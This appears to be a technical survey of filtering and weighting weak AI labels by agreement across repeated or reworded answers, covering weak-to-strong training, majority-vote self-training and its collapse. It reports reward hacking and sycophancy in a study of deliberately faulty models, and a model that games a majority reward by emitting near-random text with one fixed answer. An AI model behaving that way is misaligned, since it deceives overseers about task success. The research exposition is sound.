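Feng and colleagues measured how much of a judge's disagreement came from the wording of the prompt, the order of the replies, the interaction between the two, and repeated calls. Repeated calls accounted for 76% of the disagreement for Qwen3.6 and 88% for GPT-OSS. For Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the order of the replies was the largest source. Repeating a prompt would therefore reveal most of the inconsistency in GPT-OSS but miss the main source in Gemma 3. Adding worked examples to the prompt also increased the share of inconsistency that came from order, so a judge needs to be tested with the prompt it will be given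 in use.

Swapping the order of the two options produces more ties when a judge is consistent but sensitive to position. In groups of four votes, two in each order, lowering the temperature made Qwen produce more 2–2 ties. Breaking these ties with a coin flip instead of treating them as abstentions changed the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points. A coin flip is right half the time, so ties must have become about 20 points more common. Such ties are useful for weak labels because they identify verdicts that depend on the order, which a filter can discard.

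### Combining answers from different prompts

A plain vote counts every prompt equally, although some prompts are better than others and some are near-copies of each other. *Ask Me Anything* (2022) estimates each prompt's accuracy and the dependence between prompts without an answer key. It calls this "weak supervision", in the older sense of combining several noisy sources of labels.

The basic calculation is easiest to see with three prompts for yes-or-no questions. Suppose their errors are independent, and each prompt is equally accurate whether the answer is yes or no. If prompt $i$ has accuracy $q_i$, let $a_i = 2q_i - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If prompts $i$ and $j$ agree on a fraction $g_{ij}$ of the questions, let $c_{ij} = 2g_{ij} - 1$. Then $c_{ij} = a_i a_j$, and so

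$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

Suppose prompts 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of $c$ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $a_1 = 0.8$ and prompt 1 has an accuracy of 90%. The same method gives 80% for prompt 2 and 70% for prompt 3. If yes and no are equally common, the best weight for each vote is $\ln(q_i/(1-q_i))$, or 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85 for the three prompts. Prompts 2 and 3 can therefore narrowly outvote prompt 1 when they agree with each other.

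This calculation gives wrong accuracies when two prompts are near-copies. Suppose all three prompts are 70% accurate, but prompts 1 and 2 are so similar that they always give the same answer. Each of them agrees with prompt 3 on 58% of questions. The formula then gives prompts 1 and 2 an accuracy of 100% and prompt 3 an accuracy of 58%, because it counts the errors that prompts 1 and 2 share as evidence that both are right.

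*Ask Me Anything* reduces this problem by estimating which prompts depend on each other. In the best cases across 20 benchmarks and 14 open models, the full method beat a plain majority vote by 8.7 percentage points, and allowing for dependence improved accuracy by 9.6 points. The models tested are now old. The method also requires enough independence between prompts to make its estimates. If the supervisor has a misconception that affects every prompt, all the prompts will produce the same wrong answer, and this agreement will raise their estimated accuracy.

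Combining several wordings of a question can make results more stable, even without an estimate of each prompt's quality. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests a method that returns a set of possible answers, designed to include the right one about 90% of the time. Training the scoring model on paraphrases as well as original questions barely affected a measure of how much these sets changed, which was 0.203, compared with 0.201 after training on original questions alone. The measure fell to 0.171 only when the paraphrase-trained model combined six versions of each question at the time of answering.

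### Errors that survive rewording

Rewording the prompt cannot reveal a mistake that doesn't depend on the wording. A supervisor that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably say so whether it is asked for the capital, the capital city or the national capital. The variance between prompts is then close to zero, as it would be for a fact the supervisor knows.

SAC3's results for other models show how large this group of errors can be. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the detector only on false claims that a senator with a certain background had existed. Rewording the question let it flag 97.0% of these claims with GPT-3.5, 66.3% with Google's PaLM 2 and 61.6% with GPT-4. Repeated sampling flagged only 18.4% of the same claims with GPT-4, so rewording was still a large improvement. But more than a third of the false claims passed because GPT-4's answers to the reworded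 questions did not contradict them often enough.

Ding's audit provides similar evidence from harder questions. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant on 28% of GPQA questions, which is more than half of the questions where it was confidently wrong for anyone, so on most of these questions no participant's prompt avoided the error. This share is rough, because a question that only one participant tried would count as an error for everyone, and shared code may have made the prompts more alike than independently written ones.

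On two of the questions, every sample from every participant gave the same wrong answer under more than one of the conditions tested. The correct answer to both was B, and the models always chose C. The prompts were worded differently, but the correct letter was the same for everyone, so the options were presumably in the same order too. The models could therefore have chosen C partly because of its position, and rewording the prompts would not have revealed this.

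## Filtering and weighting weak labels by agreement

Agreement scores can be used in two simple ways when training a student. Filtering discards the labels with low agreement and trains on the rest. Weighting keeps every label but makes those with low agreement count for less. Either can help even if it misses every error the supervisor repeats consistently, because it reduces the influence of errors that vary between answers. But filtering also changes which questions the student learns from, which can matter as much as the accuracy of the labels.

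### Filtering and weighting by entropy and vote share

Guo and Yang tested both methods in 2024. They shuffled the options or reworded the question to make $N$ variants, asked the supervisor each variant once, and computed the fraction $p(y)$ of replies that gave each answer $y$. Their filter keeps the half of the questions whose fractions have the lowest entropy. Every variant of a kept question goes into the training data with the supervisor's answer to that variant. If nine replies to a kept question are Canberra and one is Sydney, the student still trains on the Sydney reply.

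The weighting method keeps all the questions and multiplies the training loss for each reply $a$ by

$$w(a) = \frac{e^{p(a)/T}}{\sum_{y} e^{p(y)/T}}, \qquad T = 0.2$$

For the ten replies about Australia's capital, vote shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become weights of 0.88, 0.07 and 0.04. The seven Canberra replies then have 97% of the total weight, compared with 70% if all ten counted equally. The formula also gives a question less total weight when the supervisor's replies disagree. Ten matching replies get a weight of 1 each, while ten different replies get 0.1 each.

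Label accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose on all four of Guo and Yang's datasets, so the score did carry information. What this did for the students is harder to read. The variants produce more training examples than the baseline has, since the baseline uses one reply per question. Guo and Yang therefore also trained students on a random sample of the new data, cut to the size of the original dataset. Averaging their results over four pairs of supervisor and student gives these accuracies:

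| Training data | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels | 82.7% | 49.7% | 67.0% | 7.1% |
| Filtered, same size | 84.1% | 50.5% | 81.6% | 7.7% |
| Filtered, all variants | 86.2% | 50.9% | 81.3% | 7.8% |
| Weighted, same size | 82.4% | 52.6% | 74.1% | 7.7% |
| Weighted, all variants | 85.6% | 52.3% | 80.6% | 8.4% |

On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible ending for a passage, more than half of the gain from filtering came from the extra variants. On MMLU, the extra variants raised one student's accuracy by about five points and lowered the other's by about five, a difference that is lost in the average. The filter itself made almost no difference to either student. With Llama2-7B supervising Llama2-13B, accuracy was 44.4% without the filter, 44.6% with it on an equal amount of data, and 50.0% with it and all the variants. With Mistral-7B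 as the student, the corresponding figures were 50.9%, 50.9%, and 45.8%.

The comparison also lacks a student trained on all the variants with no filter. Even the same-size samples include shuffled or reworded prompts, while the baseline has none, so some of their advantage could come from the variety of prompts. The gain was largest on ETHICS, but the unfiltered students there had fallen far below their supervisors, which averaged 81.6%. Filtering brought the students back to about that level.

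Keeping a fixed share of the data leaves many wrong labels when the weak supervisor is rarely right. On GSM8K, with a prompt that asked for the number before the explanation, Llama2-7B answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly. If it was about as accurate on the training questions, at least 88% of the labels in the kept half would be wrong even with a perfect ranking.

### Filtering reasoning problems by vote share

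Letting the supervisor reason before it answers makes agreement more useful on mathematics, because there are more right answers to find. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, drew ten chain-of-thought replies per question at temperature 0.6. They took the most common answer as the label and kept it if its vote share reached a threshold. Llama 3 8B supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B supervised DeepSeek 67B. The table gives the students' accuracy:

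| Minimum vote share | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.2% | 27.2% | 62.4% | 16.8% |
| 0.3 | 79.4% | 27.2% | 68.7% | 21.2% |
| 0.5 | 79.0% | 30.0% | 69.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 80.3% | 34.4% | 71.1% | 16.4% |
| 0.9 | 80.1% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 12.0% |
| 1.0 | 78.2% | 22.6% | 67.6% | not reported |
| Trained on true labels | 80.4% | 33.2% | 75.7% | 19.6% |

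At a threshold of 0.7, the Llama 3 student's PGR rose from 7% to 99% on GSM8K and from 36% to 113% on MATH. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5.1 points, compared with an average of 0.7 points for Guo and Yang's filter. Some of the improvement may come from voting rather than filtering. The loosest threshold produced 4.2 of the 5.1 points, and Shi and colleagues do not report results for a student trained on majority answers without a filter.

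No threshold worked best everywhere. On MATH, the DeepSeek student did best at 0.3, but at 0.7 it did slightly worse than with no filter. Requiring unanimity lowered the Llama 3 student's MATH score to 22.6%, below its supervisor's 23.8%. Shi and colleagues found the best thresholds by comparing test scores, so the best results somewhat overstate how well the method works, and anyone repeating it would need questions with known answers to choose a threshold.

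With such questions, one can at least choose a threshold that limits the error rate. *Trust Functions* describes a procedure that works for any score. Suppose $n$ labelled examples score above a cut-off and a fraction $\hat r$ of their weak labels are wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate above that cut-off is no higher than

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

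If 5% of 500 such labels are wrong and $\delta$ is 0.1, the bound is 9.8%. Trying several cut-offs and picking one requires dividing $\delta$ by the number tried. In the chess experiment in *Trust Functions*, which had 3,000 possible cut-offs, none could guarantee an error rate below 10% after this correction. A vote share based on ten samples has at most ten values, so the correction is smaller. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% when 5% of the labels are wrong would take about 920 labelled examples above the cut-off with the correction, compared with 460 without it.

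However, training a good student takes more than a low label error rate. In Shi and colleagues' data, label accuracy kept rising with the threshold even where the student was getting worse.

### Losing the hard questions

The problems in MATH have difficulty ratings from 1 to 5. As Shi and colleagues raised the agreement threshold, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66. The mix of topics also changed, with counting and probability falling from 10.8% of the problems to 4.3%. The supervisor's answers agree most on problems that are easy for it, so a strict filter leaves few hard problems in the student's training data, while the test set still contains them.

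Shi and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to this shift. But a stricter filter also leaves fewer examples, and they did not compare training sets of equal size to separate the two effects. A chess experiment in *Trust Functions* comes closer to separating them. The researchers trained students on 50,000 puzzles with weak labels, chosen at random either without regard to difficulty or from an easier mix that matched the difficulty of the puzzles their filter tended to select.

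| Student | Random puzzles | Easier mix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 35.9% |

Easier puzzles helped the two smaller students and hurt the two larger ones. This result comes from only one game and one model family. If the pattern is general, losing hard questions is most harmful when the student is much stronger than the supervisor, which is the case weak-to-strong research is meant to prepare for.

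Many of the labels that a filter discards are correct. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, had Qwen3-4B answer 29,434 mathematics problems eight times each. On 9,218 of them, no answer got more than six votes. Among these problems, 28% had no answer with at least half of the votes, and on the others the most common answer was right 69% of the time. By our calculation from the figures for the whole set, a filter requiring seven votes out of eight would keep about 20,200 labels, roughly 93% of them correct. It would discard about 4,600 correct labels, nearly all of them for problems that were difficult for the model.

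### Relabelling the discarded questions

Shi and colleagues try to recover the hard questions in a second stage. After training on the filtered labels, the student is usually better than its supervisor, so it can label the questions that the filter discarded. They have the student answer each of these questions several times and keep only the answers whose vote share passes a second threshold. They then train a fresh copy of the original strong model on both sets of labels.

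Relabelling raised the best PGR for Llama 3 from 99% to 121% on GSM8K and from 113% to 121% on MATH. Shi and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but their full results support this only on GSM8K. Across both model families, relabelling beat the corresponding first-stage student in 28 of the 32 combinations of first and second thresholds tried on GSM8K, but in only 12 of 28 on MATH. For Llama 3 on MATH, it helped in 4 of 15 combinations, and the best result beat the best first-stage student by 0.8 points, or four test questions.

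The second filter also matters. When Shi and colleagues added all of the student's new GSM8K answers without filtering them, accuracy fell at three of the four first-stage thresholds tested and stayed the same at the other. The student supervises itself at this stage, so the filter will miss errors the student makes consistently.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) predicts which questions the strong model can already answer and uses the strong model's own answers for those. For the rest, it uses weak labels smoothed across similar examples. The method does not need repeated answers from either model.

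Chen and colleagues instead check agreement on easier questions. For each problem on which the model is unsure, it writes up to three simpler related problems and answers each eight times. The method keeps at most two of these, each with at least six matching answers. A frozen copy of the model then receives the hard problem with worked solutions to the easier ones, and the student learns to match that copy's token probabilities. Average agreement was 0.54 on the hard problems and 0.77 on the easier ones.

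With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-4B improved from an average of 41.0% to 54.2% on five mathematics benchmarks. A published method that votes on the original problem reached 49.5%, but the comparison is inexact because it used a different training recipe. The model also supervised itself. Nobody seems to have tried the idea with a separate weak supervisor, whose easier problems might be too easy to teach a strong student much.

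### PGR above 100%

A PGR above 100% means that the student trained on weak labels did better than the one trained on true labels. This is possible because the "ceiling" is the score of one particular training run, which may be lower than the best score the model could reach.

Some of these results are partly noise. On MATH, the DeepSeek supervisor and ceiling were only 8.2 points apart, and the test had 500 problems. One extra correct answer adds 2.4 percentage points to PGR, and sampling error in the student's accuracy can easily move PGR by 20 points. When Shi and colleagues repeated the test on about 5,000 problems, the best first-stage PGR fell from 120% to 99%. The best two-stage PGR fell from 127% to 107%, but stayed above 100%.

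Filtered weak labels can also produce a real gain over true labels because the filter chooses better questions. In the chess experiments, a Qwen3-14B student scored 44.1% after training on weak labels selected by the researchers' filter, and 39.9% after training on the same number of true labels. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the weak labels with true ones, the student scored 43.6%, so almost all of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Difficulty alone can't explain the advantage, since training on the easier mix of random puzzles made this student worse.

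### Agreement compared with a probe

The filter in those chess experiments is a probe of the weak supervisor's internal activations. *Trust Functions* compares it with several other filters, all of which keep the same number of labels. One of them keeps questions on which two different weak supervisors agree. The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks for four of the eight students:

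| Student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Two supervisors agree | Probe | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Filtering by agreement helped the OLMo students but did worse than picking labels at random for the three largest Qwen students. One possible reason is that two weak models agree mainly on easy questions, which would fit the chess results, but the researchers did not test this.

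*Trust Functions* summarises these results as "recovery", which measures the student's gain over its own untrained score rather than over the supervisor's. Averaged over all eight students, recovery was 69% for random labels, 71% for agreement and 100% for the probe. Recovery is more demanding here than the usual PGR, which would be 78% for Qwen3-14B before any training because its supervisor scored only 52.6%.

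The experiment does not include repeated answers from one supervisor, so it doesn't show how well a vote share would have done. The probe also has an advantage over agreement because it learns from questions with known answers. A probe trained on MMLU had an average AUROC of 0.92 on other multiple-choice benchmarks, but one trained on chess had an AUROC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. More labelled data also helped, raising the AUROC on chess from 0.84 with 1,000 labelled puzzles to 0.96 with 50,000. A probe therefore looks like the better filter where there are plenty of easier labelled questions in the same format, while agreement remains an option where there are none.

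### Agreement on similar examples

A label may deserve more trust if the supervisors also agree about similar examples. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *DC-W2S* to train a model that grades each step of an argument about how switching off one gene affects another. Their weak labels came from a Qwen3-32B judge, prompted with three kinds of context, and from smaller models that tried to complete the argument from each step. A smaller model's label for a step was "correct" if at least half of its attempts from that step reached the right conclusion.

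For each step, Chan and colleagues computed one minus the variance of the labels, counting "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0. They then averaged this score over the 20 steps with the most similar text. This average measures how much the supervisors agree about the neighbouring steps, not whether the neighbours have the same label as the step itself. They split each score into high and low, which gave four groups, and trained graders on different combinations of these groups. The table shows the graders' F1 scores for picking out good arguments about a type of cell that was absent from the training data. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

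| Supervisors agree on the step | Supervisors agree on similar steps | F1, this group alone | F1, added to the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.4 | |
| Yes | No | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| No | Yes | 57.5 | 64.7 |
| No | No | 52.4 | 64.2 |

Labels with more agreement were more useful on their own, although the groups also differ in size. The first group contained about 62% of the labels and did nearly as well as the whole set, which scored 64.0, so selecting by agreement reduced the data needed. But adding any of the other groups improved the result slightly, even the one with neither kind of agreement. Chan and colleagues suggest that this group includes some steps that are difficult rather than wrongly labelled, which is the same problem that strict filters have with hard mathematics questions.

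This also doesn't test one supervisor's repeated answers, because although the judge's three prompts resemble prompt variants, the score pools their labels with labels from other models. More importantly, every labeller used the true final answer, so the method finds reliable labels for the steps only when that answer is already known.

### Whether to filter or weight

Weighting is a compromise between filtering and using every label equally. Take the earlier example of 1,000 questions, in which the supervisor knows 600, is misled on 150 and is unsure about 250. The table shows what share of the training weight goes to correct labels if we use the most common answer to each question:

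| Method | Ten samples per question | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|
| Count every label equally | 75% | 85% |
| Weight by vote share | 78% | 83% |
| Keep vote shares of 0.8 or more | 80% | 80% |

Weighting always ranks second of the three here, and it keeps the hard questions in the training set. It doesn't help with the misleading questions, because their wrong labels get as much weight as the labels on the easy ones.

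It is unclear from Guo and Yang's results whether filtering or weighting is better in practice. Across all variants, filtering was more accurate in 10 of 16 comparisons and weighting in 5, with one tie. Filtering did better on HellaSwag and on average on ETHICS, while weighting did better on average on MMLU and GSM8K, where the supervisors were least accurate. Filtering lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU to 45.8%, while weighting avoided most of that loss, reaching 50.7%. Guo and Yang point out that filtering tends to be more stable because it leaves the training procedure unchanged, while weighting may take longer to converge.

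Evidence from self-training favours a gradual weight over a sharp cut-off. *RESTRAIN* (2025) trains a model on its own answers and weights them by the number of votes they received. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the chance that the most common answer was right fell almost linearly as its votes decreased. No vote count separated reliable labels from unreliable ones, so any cut-off would have been somewhat arbitrary.

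Both approaches have also worked with confidence scores that need only one pass. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies, then used it to label more pairs. If the model scores the preferred reply $s^+$ and the other $s^-$, the label's weight is

$$2\,\sigma(s^+ - s^-) - 1, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

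A score difference of 3 gives a weight of 0.91, and a difference of 0.1 gives 0.05. If the model drew its verdicts at random with the probabilities these scores imply, this weight would be the vote margin after unlimited samples. When a model provides such scores, the margin can therefore be estimated without repeated sampling.

Training on only the most confident 30% of these weak labels worked better than training on all of them, and better than training on human labels. Weighting all the labels worked better than using them equally. The weighted method, with human labels for only 20% of the data, also outperformed standard training with human labels for all the data. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once and measured success with another reward model, so small differences between the methods may not mean much. Preference labels are also unusually noisy because people often disagree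 about which reply is better. Discarding close calls may therefore do less harm than discarding hard mathematics problems.

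## What training on consensus does to repeated errors

As in the earlier example of 1,000 questions, an agreement filter removes most scattered errors and keeps most stable ones. The remaining errors can do more damage than the same number of random ones because they tend to follow a pattern that the student can learn.

### Random errors and patterned errors

Suppose two supervisors each label the capitals of 100 countries, and the capital is also the largest city in 80 of them. The first supervisor always names the largest city. The second knows the capitals but names a random wrong city one time in five. Both sets of labels are about 80% correct.

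A student that learns the simplest rule fitting the second set will name capitals, because no simple rule predicts that set's errors. In the first set, "name the largest city" fits all 100 labels, while "name the capital" fits only 80. A student trained on that set will learn to answer Sydney for Australia and will make the same kind of mistake on countries outside the training data. More countries would help the second supervisor's student but would only give the first supervisor's student more evidence for the wrong rule.

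Repeated sampling would catch only the second supervisor's errors, which would probably have averaged out anyway.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper limit on the trained model's error for questions with two possible answers. The limit is the sum of three terms: how badly the model fits its training labels, the average chance that a majority label is wrong, and a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Adding training examples reduces only the third term. Taking more samples per question only brings the second term close to the share of questions on which the labeller's most likely answer is wrong. The trained model can still do better than its labels, because the result is an upper limit.

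Whether a student model learns its supervisor's errors depends partly on what it already knows. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that score well. They replaced some of the correct answers used for scoring with wrong ones. Qwen models, which had seen a lot of mathematics in earlier training, still improved on new mathematics problems. A Llama model did worse on new problems once half or more of the answers were wrong, yet its reward during training was about the same however many were wrong, so it had probably memorised the wrong answers. A student that knows little about a subject therefore seems more likely to learn its supervisor's errors.

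### Training on a model's own majority answers

The closest evidence about training on consensus comes from experiments that train a model on its own most common answers. The supervisor and the student are the same model, so the student starts with the same mistakes as its labels. A stronger student might already answer some of the questions correctly and be less likely to adopt the wrong labels. The risk of reinforcing repeated errors could therefore be lower in weak-to-strong training than in these experiments.

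Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, had Llama 3 8B answer each mathematics problem eight times. They paired a reply that gave the most common answer with one that gave the least common answer, and trained the model to prefer the first. They used a problem only if the most common answer had at least half of the votes, and they weighted each pair by

$$w = \frac{\text{votes for the preferred answer} - \text{votes for the rejected answer}}{\text{number of replies}}$$

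For the ten replies about Australia's capital, the preferred answer is Canberra with seven votes, the rejected one is Melbourne with one, and the weight is 0.6. After training, the new model answered the problems again and the process repeated. The table shows accuracy with one answer per question:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Own majority answers, one round | 61.0% | 17.4% |
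| Own majority answers, two rounds | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| True answers, two rounds | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Training on majority answers worked almost as well as training on true ones. On GSM8K, the trained model's single answers were also more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote over eight answers (51.8%), so the training did more than teach the model to give the answer that would have won its original vote.

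Some of this gain may come from starting with a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, applied a similar method to two instruction-tuned models. Accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 84.2% to 85.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90.0% to 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. On the hardest MATH problems, the gains were 2.5 and 4.2 points.

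Jang and colleagues also found that replies with high-agreement answers often contain faulty reasoning, even when the answer is right. In their illustration, a model correctly picks 0°C as the temperature of ice, but only because its reasoning treats 32°C, 100°C and 212°C as boiling points. Rewarding that reply could teach the model that water boils at 32°C. Rewarding replies for matching the true answer can have the same effect, so the problem is not specific to voting.

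After a model is trained on consensus, the same vote share is also weaker evidence that its answer is correct. Prasad and colleagues' model became more consistent after the first round, so they raised the minimum vote share from 0.5 to 0.7 on GSM8K and to 0.6 on MATH. They also had to draw extra replies at a higher temperature to find answers to reject.

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which updates the labels throughout training. The model answers each unlabelled test question many times, and every reply that matches the majority answer earns a reward. After each update, the model answers again, so the majority may change. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and the average relative gain over four benchmarks was 76%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that the method produced gains of more than 20 points for some combinations of model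 and task and almost none for others. The large gains came only where the model was already well suited to the task.

### How a wrong majority grows

Rewarding the majority answer makes it more common, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Sydney 50% of the time, Canberra 40% and Melbourne 10%, and each round of training doubles the odds of the answer that wins the vote. If Sydney wins every time, its share reaches 97% after five rounds, and Canberra's falls to about 2%. If Canberra had started at 50% and Sydney at 40%, the same training would have made the model right 97% of the time.

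*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for its most likely answer drives that answer's probability towards 1. This raises accuracy on questions where that answer is correct and lowers it where the answer is wrong. On the 1,000 questions from the earlier example, training could raise accuracy from 65.5% to 85%, but the model's repeated answers to each question would then all agree, so agreement could no longer help to find the wrong ones.

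*CoRE* (2026) points out that a wrong majority label can still teach the model something, because it also penalises other wrong answers. This only helps when the wrong answers are scattered. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Sydney 90% of the time and Canberra 10%, the label penalises only the correct replies.

Average accuracy can hide this process. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems while three small models trained on their own majority answers. Across two sets of mathematics problems, the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and kept solving them. They got worse at 21.6% and learned to solve only 0.7% that they had failed before.

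The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse at 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, although its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Among the problems that it got worse at or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none by the last third. Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8% of the problems. It could already solve most of them, so its majority answers were usually right.

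Lin and colleagues emphasise that problems on which the model got worse outnumbered newly learned ones by 31 to 1. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because any large enough drop in accuracy counts as getting worse, while a rise counts as learning only if the model could not solve the problem before. Most of the improvement came from problems the model had previously solved some of the time.

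They also found a warning sign that can be detected without an answer key. The majority answers changed often early in training, while right and wrong answers were still competing, and then settled before test accuracy fell. Their remedy reduces the reward while a problem's majority answer is unstable, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and often skips problems where one answer has become dominant after competing with others. With this remedy, the share of problems on which Llama-3.2-3B got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

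### Training collapse

Continued training can also create errors that the model did not make before. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority answer among its own 32 replies to each problem. With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well on separate competition tests as one trained on true answers. With the third, DAPO (17,398 problems), test accuracy rose for roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply.

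The reward jumped at the same time because the model had started to answer every problem with almost random text followed by the same final answer. All its replies then agreed, which earned nearly the maximum reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

This kind of collapse cannot happen when a student trains once on fixed labels from a separate supervisor, because the student's answers don't affect the labels. It becomes possible if the student repeatedly relabels its own training data. Shi and colleagues' method carries less of this risk because it relabels the discarded questions only once.

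Most runs do not collapse. Wang and colleagues tested the standard majority reward with five small models on six benchmarks and measured final rather than peak accuracy. By our count, accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations, fell in four and collapsed in three. Some of the falls were severe, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B's drop from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines for three other Qwen models that trained on majority answers to MATH problems.

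### Abstaining when the votes are scattered

A common training algorithm, GRPO, makes weak majorities especially influential. It compares each reply's reward with the average for the same question and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction $f$ of the replies match the majority answer, each of them gets a score of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

A reply that gives the most common answer gets a score of 2 if that answer has 20% of the votes, but only 0.33 if it has 90%. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) responded by rewarding the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points, so that no answer gets a positive label when the votes are too scattered. Their method also penalises answers that are both rare (under 12.5% of the votes) and written with above-average uncertainty about each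 token.

With 32 replies per question, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks from 41.6% to 49.3%. Most of the gain came from Minerva, a set of science-based mathematics problems on which the standard method broke down. The average gain on the other four was 2.8 points.

For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, abstaining lowered accuracy on Minerva from 31.6% to 29.5%. Correct answers on Minerva can take several forms, which splits their votes, so the method often assigned no positive label. On AIME 2025, the same model scored 8.4% with the full method, 3.9% without the abstention rule and 1.2% without the penalties. Identifying answers that were probably wrong seems to have mattered at least as much as being careful about which ones to reward.

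Abstaining when agreement is low does not filter out wrong answers that the model gives consistently. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital 90% of the time and Canberra 10%, the wrong answer easily passes both thresholds. Wang and colleagues likewise say that their remedy addresses only sampling variation. Correcting a popular wrong answer takes outside information, such as the results from the tool that checks the model's work in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

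When every reply to a question matches, GRPO gives each one a score of zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so training does not strengthen an error that is already unanimous. A separate student can still learn the supervisor's unanimous errors, because they are among the labels it trains on.

### Consistency training on models with known faults

Models can repeat bad behaviour as well as wrong answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods that train a model to be more consistent with itself. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have a particular fault, producing 108 faulty models, and measured how often the fault appeared before and after consistency training.

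The four faults were reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice), reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, and sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, a user proposed a wrong greatest common divisor, and the faulty model confirmed it.

Five of the methods produce new training labels:

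- Self-Confidence draws three replies and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse-Decoding generates replies with different decoding procedures and has a separate ranking model choose one.
- Multi-View Consistency asks for an ordinary reply, a reply with written-out reasoning and a reply in a structured data format. It keeps an example only if the ordinary reply agrees with at least one of the others.
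- Self-Refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
- Self-Rewarding asks the model to score its own reply and adds the score to the label.

The other two methods compare a plain prompt with a version that contains a biasing cue, such as the user's wrong answer. Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) trains the model to give the same reply to both, and Activation Consistency Training (ACT) trains it to have similar internal activations for both. Multi-View Consistency is therefore the only method that filters by agreement across answer formats, and none of the seven takes a vote over repeated samples.

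| Fault | Runs in which it became less common, all methods | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Misleading clue | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Sycophancy usually increased, while reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually decreased. Multi-View Consistency followed this pattern. It reduced emergent misalignment in 76% of runs but increased sycophancy more often than not.

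A natural explanation is that consistency training preserves stable behaviour and removes unstable behaviour. Africa and Mani found some support for this when they compared labels from an 8B and a 70B model. The two models' labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely.

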